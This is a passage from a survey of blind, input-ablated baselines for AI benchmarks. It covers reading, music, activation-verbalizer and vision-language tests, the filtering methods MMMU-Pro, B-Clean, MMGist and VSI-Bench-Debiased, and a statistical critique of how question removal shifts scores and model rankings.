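| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a story, and the question is the next sentence with a word missing. A model can often fill in a missing preposition from the rest of the sentence, without the story. Including the story even lowered one model's scores slightly.

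Kaushik and Lipton consider CNN the best designed of the fill-in-the-blank benchmarks they tested. CNN and Who-did-What both use news articles, but CNN replaces all names with codes so that a model can't use what it remembers about a person or company. The question-only score is lower on CNN, which seems to support this view, but CNN also has more possible answers. It has about 26 per article, which puts chance near 4%, while Who-did-What has an average of 3.5 per question, which puts chance at about 29%. Relative to chance, the question alone helped more on CNN (about 22 points) than on Who-did-What (about 13). Giving the model the real article also helped more on CNN, raising accuracy by 52 points, compared with 25 on Who-did-What.

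SQuAD was the hardest benchmark to answer without the real passage, because a model has to pick the answer out of the passage and had almost no chance of finding it among random words. This may not hold for current models, because SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia and a language model trained on Wikipedia can probably answer many of the questions from memory.

Kaushik and Lipton also tested whether models needed the whole story. On the Children's Book Test, one model scored about the same at filling in missing names with only the last sentence (22.8%) as with all 20 (22.6%). But another model scored 74.9% on the same kind of question with the full story, so the first may have been unable to use the other 19 sentences. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) uses a more flexible version of this test, in which researchers train a system on full passages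 and then give it only a chosen percentage of each one. They also train a separate system without any passages to measure how many questions it can answer from world knowledge.

The 2018 paper recommends that anyone who publishes a reading benchmark, or a new model for one, also report scores with only the passage and with only the question. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a new method is better at connecting questions with passages or only at guessing from passages. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that many researchers leave these tests out because the results make a benchmark look less impressive.

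### Music questions without the music

An audio language model is usually a text model that developers have trained further on sound, so it can answer questions about a recording without hearing it. *Are you really listening?* (2025) tested text-only models on MuChoMusic, a leading benchmark of questions about music, and the models scored up to 56.4%, well above chance. The paper concludes that such benchmarks mostly test reasoning rather than hearing.

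The paper also introduces a Perceptual Index, which uses the probabilities that text-only models assign to the options to estimate how much a question depends on the sound. Suppose the question is which instrument plays the solo in a bluegrass tune, and the options are a banjo, a pipe organ, a sitar and a gong. A text-only model will give the banjo a high probability, so the question requires little listening. If the other options are a fiddle, a mandolin and a guitar, the probabilities should be more even. The researchers used the index to generate harder wrong options like these.

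Text-only models scored at chance on the resulting questions. This is partly because the researchers chose the options by how text-only models responded to them. Better evidence that the questions require listening is that audio models got worse when noise replaced the music. If the text had still been enough for those models, the noise should have made little difference, unless the unfamiliar sound confused them.

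Some questions in a July 2026 benchmark could still be answered without the music. *Music I Care About* (2026) describes a way to generate questions about almost any piece of music, given as a recording, an image of the score or a score written in text symbols. To check that the questions needed the music, the researchers removed it or replaced it with noise. For text scores, the replacement was a score that followed the rules of the notation but made no musical sense. Test scores fell clearly in both cases but stayed above chance. The researchers attribute the above-chance results to the incorrect answer options and suggest improving those options with the method from *Are you really listening?*.

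Much less is known about sound than about images and video. Song and colleagues, for instance, audited only video benchmarks that a model could answer without sound.

### Descriptions of a model's internal states

The input to a test can also be another model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing a text. A "verbalizer" is a language model that receives a target model's activations and a question about them, and answers in ordinary language. Researchers hope verbalizers can reveal things about a model that its output doesn't show.

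*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether the tests used to evaluate verbalizers require access to activations. Suppose that the target model reads a sentence about the Louvre, and the question is which country the sentence concerns. If the verbalizer answers "France", that doesn't show it read the target's activations, because any model that saw the sentence could have given the same answer. The researchers therefore compared verbalizers with a model that received only the original text. On some tasks, the verbalizers' descriptions contained no information beyond what a model could get from the text.

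This control differs from an ordinary blind test because it replaces the activations with the text they came from, instead of only removing them. The reason is that the activations depend on nothing except the text X and the target model M:

H = M(X).

A photograph contains facts about the world that the question leaves out. Activations contain only what the target model has computed from its text, so anything they add to the text must be about the model. This is the "privileged information" of the title. It could include a false belief the target has about the Louvre, but not the museum's real location.

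The verbalizer is often a copy of the target, which makes the problem worse because it has the same knowledge and can answer from its own memory. The researchers also tried pairing models from different families, with Ministral describing the activations of Llama 3. They consider this promising but say it needs more work.

A good test would use questions whose answers differ between models. For example, researchers could train two copies of a model on different false facts, give both the same text, and ask the verbalizer which false fact each copy learned. A verbalizer that relied only on the text would give the same answer for both and could be right about at most one, just as a question-only model can be right about at most one photograph in each VQA v2 pair.

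## Removing guessable questions, and its effect on scores and rankings

Benchmark designers can respond to a high blind score by deleting the questions that models can guess, rewriting them, or writing new ones whose text doesn't hint at the answer. Most of these repairs lower models' scores, but a lower score alone doesn't show that a repair worked, because deleting any easy questions would also lower scores.

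### MMMU-Pro

The best-known repair started from MMMU, which has about 11,500 college-level questions. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, changed it in three steps:

1. Four text-only models, including Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B, answered the questions ten times each without the images. They had to choose an answer even if they said they needed the image. If at least three of the four were right more than five times, the researchers dropped the question. They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 in each of 30 subjects.
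2. GPT-4o wrote extra wrong options, usually raising the number of options from four to ten. Claude 3.5 filtered them and people checked them twice. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions with no clear connection to their image, leaving 1,730.
3. Annotators photographed or took screenshots of each question on a display, so that the model receives the question, options and figure as one picture.

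The table shows what happened to four of the models.

| | MMMU | Filtered, four options | Filtered, ten options | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% |

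The text-only filter, which was aimed most directly at guessable questions, lowered these scores by only four to five points. Adding options lowered them more, partly because a random guess is less likely to be right with ten options than with four. If GPT-4o knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, its scores would mean that it knew 53% of the answers with four options and 47% with ten. By this estimate, about half of its 10.7-point drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. The other half could come from weaker textual clues, or from new wrong options that are harder to rule out even with the image.

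The screenshots changed the rankings most. VILA-1.5-40B was 12th of 22 models on MMMU, 10th with ten answer options and 21st with screenshots, where it scored barely above chance. But using screenshots also tests how well a model reads text in a picture. Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) measured how much this lowers scores in *VMMU*, a set of Vietnamese exam questions presented as page images. When they supplied the words as text and cropped the picture to the figure, every model they tested improved, by seven points on average.

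Putting the question in a screenshot doesn't remove textual shortcuts either, since a model that can read the question can still guess from it. It also makes the usual blind test impossible, because removing the image removes the question. Researchers would have to cover the figure and leave the words visible.

Blind accuracy on MMMU-Pro is high again. Asadi and colleagues tested three frontier models without the images, and they scored between 44.6% and 49.6%. The researchers describe their version as having four options, so the results show how well the filter still works but not whether the extra options help. The filter kept any question that only one or two of its four models could answer, and newer models have more knowledge than those four did. Some of the questions may also have entered training data since 2024.

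### B-Clean

To keep up with new models, Asadi and colleagues propose filtering the benchmark again for each comparison. Their method, B-Clean, runs every model in the comparison once without the images and removes each question that any of them answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. An optional step, which the researchers skipped, also removes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer.

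They applied B-Clean to three benchmarks and removed between 74% and 77% of the questions. The table shows accuracy with images before and after.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

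After cleaning, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, while Gemini-3-Pro stayed first. Asadi and colleagues regard the change as a sign that guessing had partly inflated the original rankings. The new order is uncertain, because the two models are about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.1's loss of its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is less likely to be noise.

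It is odd that removing questions from MMMU-Pro barely changed Gemini-2.5-Pro's score. The model had answered about two thirds of the removed questions correctly without the images, but with the images it did no better on them than on the questions that were kept.

### How many questions luck removes

B-Clean removes a question after a single correct answer, so it also removes questions that a model guessed by luck. The calculations in this part are not from the paper. Suppose that a four-option test is flawless and the text says nothing about the answers. Three models that guess independently will all miss a question with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so the filter will remove

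1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

of the test. With five options, the share is 49%. Removing three quarters of a benchmark is therefore much weaker evidence of a problem than it sounds.

A rough correction for MMMU-Pro treats every question as either answerable from the text by at least one model or a pure guess for all three. If s is the answerable share, then

s + (1 − s) × 0.58 = 0.75,

which gives an s of about 41%. If the models always made the same guess, luck would remove only 25% of the other questions, and s would be about 67%. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Either way, many of the questions are guessable, but probably well under three quarters.

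The problem gets worse with more models. If a question is removed whenever any model guesses it correctly, ten models guessing at random would leave only about 6% of a flawless four-option test. With 27 such models, a pool of 23,250 questions would shrink to about ten.

Repeating each question would help. If B-Clean required more than five correct answers in ten, as MMMU-Pro's filter did, a model guessing independently each time would meet that threshold on 2% of four-option questions, and three such models would remove only about 6% of the test. Repetition doesn't help when a model has a fixed preference for one option, but MMMU-Pro also required at least three of four models to meet the threshold, which offers some protection. If each model independently stuck to one random option, at least three would be right on about 5% of questions.

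### Scores below chance on MicroVQA

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is worse than random guessing. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having five options, which would put chance at 20%. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) reports chance as 22.0% for the full benchmark, so some questions must have fewer than five options. GPT-5.1 got about 37 of the 240 questions right, and guessing would get 48 to 53 right on average. A random guesser would score that low between 1% and 5% of the time.

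The filter itself can produce such a score. GPT-5.1 answered every remaining question wrongly without the image, so whenever it gives the same answer with the image, it is wrong again. If it ignored the images and always repeated its earlier answers, it would score zero, while the filter doesn't lower a random guesser's expected score.

More generally, removing questions that blind models answer correctly raises the share of questions whose text points to a wrong answer. Suppose a four-option test has three equal groups of questions. A blind model is right 80% of the time on the first group, where the text favours the right answer, 25% on the second, where the text is uninformative, and 5% on the third, where the text is misleading. B-Clean with three independent blind models would keep less than 1% of the first group, 42% of the second and 86% of the third. Two thirds of the remaining questions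 would be misleading, and a new blind model would score about 12%.

Misleading questions can be useful, since a model has to use the image to get them right. But a test made mostly of them is a poor measure of how well a model does on typical questions. On the full MicroVQA, adding the images raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 17.7 points, which would be surprising if its ability to use them were below chance.

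Questions with errors in the answer key also stay in the benchmark after filtering, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong with or without the image. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating scores on a cleaned benchmark as absolute measures, or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't part of the cleaning.

### MMGist

Yuan and colleagues filtered their much larger pool of 23,250 questions and found that the ranking of models barely changed. To create MMGist, they removed questions in three stages:

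| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Blind accuracy above 50% (80% for yes/no questions) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Accuracy with images above 90% | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Wrong answer key, ambiguous question or unreliable scoring | 1,569 | 7,262 |

The second stage used 12 models of varying ability. In the third, five models reviewed suspicious questions, and people then checked those the models had flagged as faulty. The final set contains 31.2% of the original questions, but only 15.7% of those from MMMU.

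Across 27 models, the average score fell by 20.3 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to all three problems, and the published total doesn't show how much came from guessable questions. The second stage automatically lowers scores, even if none of the questions it removes could be guessed. For example, a model that scores 95% on those questions and 50% on the others loses about 16 points. The drop was largest for questions that require expert knowledge (from 72.9% to 40.3%) and smallest for visual logic puzzles (from 31.1% to 22.5%), which fits the idea that models can answer many knowledge questions from text.

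Yuan and colleagues also report that MMGist separates models 78% better, as measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their average). Most of the increase comes from dividing by a lower average. The gap between the top five and bottom five models grew by only 20%, from 26.9 to 32.3 points, though that is still a useful gain for a test with less than a third as many questions.

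### Why the rankings changed in one study and not in the other

Yuan and colleagues measure agreement between the old and new rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the change in a model's rank and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where 1 means that the order is identical. MMGist's correlation with the original pool is 0.98. The top four models kept their places, and 21 of the 27 moved by at most one.

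This statistic depends heavily on the number of models. Swapping two neighbours lowers ρ to 0.5 when there are three models, but only to 0.999 when there are 27. The 27 models also ranged from 39.7% to 77.3% on the original pool, so most were too far apart for filtering to reorder them. By contrast, two of the three models in the B-Clean study were only 0.4 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM before cleaning.

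Models with similar scores also changed places in MMGist. GPT-5 fell from fifth to eighth, overtaken by three models that had started within half a point of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 18th to 22nd, the largest change. Haiku was one of the five models used in the blind filter, which might have put it at a disadvantage, but the other four moved by at most two places in either direction. The two studies are therefore compatible, since filtering can reorder models with similar scores but rarely reorders models whose scores are far apart.

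MMGist uses 40 blind answers per question, so it is much less likely than B-Clean to remove a question because of one lucky guess. But it keeps questions that models answer correctly up to half the time without the image, which is well above chance for four options. B-Clean removes nearly all such questions, along with many sound ones.

A high rank correlation doesn't prove that the original benchmarks measured vision. If models with better language skills also tend to have better vision, a test of either skill will rank them similarly. A change in ranking doesn't prove that the filter worked either, because the smaller test has more random error and a different mix of subjects.

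### Iterative pruning and VSI-Bench-Debiased

Brown and colleagues use the bias scores from their stress-test to decide which questions to remove. In iterative pruning, they remove the questions with the highest scores, repeat the stress-test on the rest, and continue until they have removed a chosen number or no score exceeds a threshold. Repeating the test is necessary because removing questions can create new patterns. For example, if a designer deletes most of the questions whose answer is "2", "3" may become the best guess.

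They made the released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with handwritten filters for each type of question rather than with this procedure. The filters, based on patterns the stress-test had revealed, removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%). The table shows the effect on LLaVA-Video-7B after training on 10,000 similar questions.

| | With video | Without video | Input gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
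| Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Random removal of 54% | | | 12.4 |

The lower blind score is expected, because the researchers removed questions that are easy to answer from text. The comparison with random removal is more informative. Removing questions at random left the input gain at 12.4 points on average (standard deviation 0.6 over ten repetitions), so the increase to 16.7 depends on which questions were removed. Neither the MMMU-Pro nor the MMGist study compares its filter with random removal.

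Automatic pruning did less well. Removing the same number of questions within each question type raised the input gain to between 14.1 and 14.7. Ranking all multiple-choice questions together and all numerical questions together, then removing 19.5%, didn't change the gain. As a check, Brown and colleagues also removed 100 questions from MMMU, where the stress-test had found little to learn. The input gain of LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range for random removal. This is a weak check, because the same model's gain hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

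Pruning discards some evidence about vision along with the shortcuts. The average gain from video rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points when 54% of questions were removed, so video must have added about nine points on the removed questions.

Filtering also changed what the benchmark tests. It removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, leaving 54 medium questions and 212 easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore present VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate test, not a replacement. Among the seven models they tested, InternVL3-9B rose from fifth to third, overtaking two models that had been less than two points ahead. The new mix of questions may have contributed to this change.

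The debiased set still contains some shortcuts. Training on similar questions raises LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score by 11.7 points on this set, compared with 18.8 on the original. The researchers haven't repeated the stress-test on the debiased set. They also note that no single set of questions is the correct one to remove, because text-only models differ in how they rank the questions.

### Rewriting questions

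Rewriting a guessable question instead of removing it keeps its subject in the benchmark. Burgess and colleagues had to do this while making MicroVQA. Twelve biologists wrote the questions and answers, and a language model turned them into multiple-choice items. GPT-4o answered 93% of these correctly without the images, often because the wrong options were vague or biologically implausible.

The researchers improved the format and then used a system of language models called RefineBot. One model answers a question and explains how it got there. If the first model used a shortcut, such as noticing that an option names a process that never happens inside a virus, another model rewrites the question and the wrong options to block it. A third checks that the meaning hasn't changed. The cycle repeats until the first model gets the question wrong, a rewrite fails the check, or the system reaches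 a limit on attempts.

After RefineBot rewrote the questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 with the images fell from 81.6% to 52.8%, a relative fall of 35%. GPT-4o, which took part in the rewriting, had the largest relative fall of the seven models tested (41%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also took part, fell by 37%, slightly less than Pixtral-Large (38%), which didn't. Burgess and colleagues report a small bias against the models used in the rewriting and acknowledge that it makes comparisons less fair. Rewriting questions until a model fails may also favour misleading text, as B-Clean does.

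The human work took roughly 600 to 800 hours for the whole benchmark. Each question took an expert 30 to 40 minutes to write and about five minutes to check after the rewriting. Newer models still score between 32% and 45% on the benchmark without the images. Kulgod and colleagues rebuilt their driving questions with much less work by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, but this method requires many questions with interchangeable answers.

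### Paired items and synthetic images

In a paired design such as VQA v2 or NaturalBench, the same question comes with two images that have different answers. Knowing more doesn't help a model get both right from the text alone, so the design should keep working as language models improve. But the second image has to be found or made, and for 22% of the VQA v2 questions none was found. A score that requires both answers to be right is also harder to compare with ordinary accuracy.

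*TopoPerception* goes further by using the same question and options for every image. Zhou and colleagues generate maze-like black-and-white patterns and ask about their topology, such as how many separate pieces or holes a pattern has. These properties depend on the whole image, so a model can't find the answer in one small part of it. The patterns come in three types, in equal numbers, and two of the five options are never correct.

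Because the text never changes, a model that doesn't use the image can't score above 33.3% on average. The number of possible patterns also grows exponentially with the size of the grid, so memorising them is impractical for large grids. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on 300 images at the easiest level, and the models scored between 12.0% and 33.3%. Each model chose the options in nearly the same proportions for all three types of pattern, so its answers hardly depended on the images.

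They also report that models with stronger reasoning did worse within each company's range, and suggest that reasoning in language may interfere with vision. The scores don't support this. If a model's choices don't depend on the image, its expected accuracy is

(share of its answers that name one of the three possible types) / 3.

OpenAI's o3 scored 12.0%, mainly because it tended to choose an option that was never correct. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 33.3% by avoiding such options, so its higher score doesn't mean that it saw the patterns any better.

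Synthetic tests are easy to extend, but they measure a narrow ability. Someone who wants to know whether a model can read X-rays or charts learns little from its score on abstract patterns. Zhou and colleagues compare their test to Raven's matrices, an intelligence test that uses abstract shapes to reduce the effect of prior knowledge, and say that synthetic and natural images complement each other. A test also can't rank models if they all perform at chance.

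### Private test sets

Asadi and colleagues argue that any public benchmark will eventually end up in developers' training data, and they recommend private or regularly updated ones. Keeping questions private prevents a model from memorising them, but a model can still answer the refrigerator question from general knowledge the first time it sees it.

Private questions can also share patterns with public ones. The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on ReXVQA's public chest X-ray questions did well on held-out questions. So a private set needs the same checks as a public one, but outside researchers can't easily run them. The organisation that keeps the questions also has to test every new model itself, and with commercial models this usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers.

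### Reporting blind scores

The easiest option is to leave the benchmark unchanged and publish each model's blind score next to its ordinary one. Asadi and colleagues recommend doing this routinely. It requires one extra run per model, discards no questions and stays up to date because every new model gets its own blind score.

Such reports can distinguish models without filtering out any questions. On MMMU-Pro, the images added 28.1 points to GPT-5.1's score and 18.4 to Gemini-2.5-Pro's, although the two models were nearly level after B-Clean. On MedXpertQA-MM, where their ordinary scores were almost the same, the images added 21.7 points for GPT-5.1 and 16.7 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. These figures use all the questions, so they have less random error than scores on the quarter that B-Clean kept.

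However, input gain shouldn't replace accuracy in a ranking. A model that scores 80% blind can gain at most 20 points, while one that scores 25% blind can gain 75, so ranking by input gain would penalise models for knowing more. It would also reward models for refusing to answer when the image is missing, since refusals lower the blind score. A useful report therefore includes accuracy with and without the image, chance accuracy, the prompt and the number of refusals.

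Publishing a blind score leaves the guessable questions in the benchmark, so a developer can still raise the headline score by using a more knowledgeable language model, and many readers will look only at that score. If designers also release the blind answers to each question, other researchers can filter the questions using their own thresholds, without having to agree on one filtered version.
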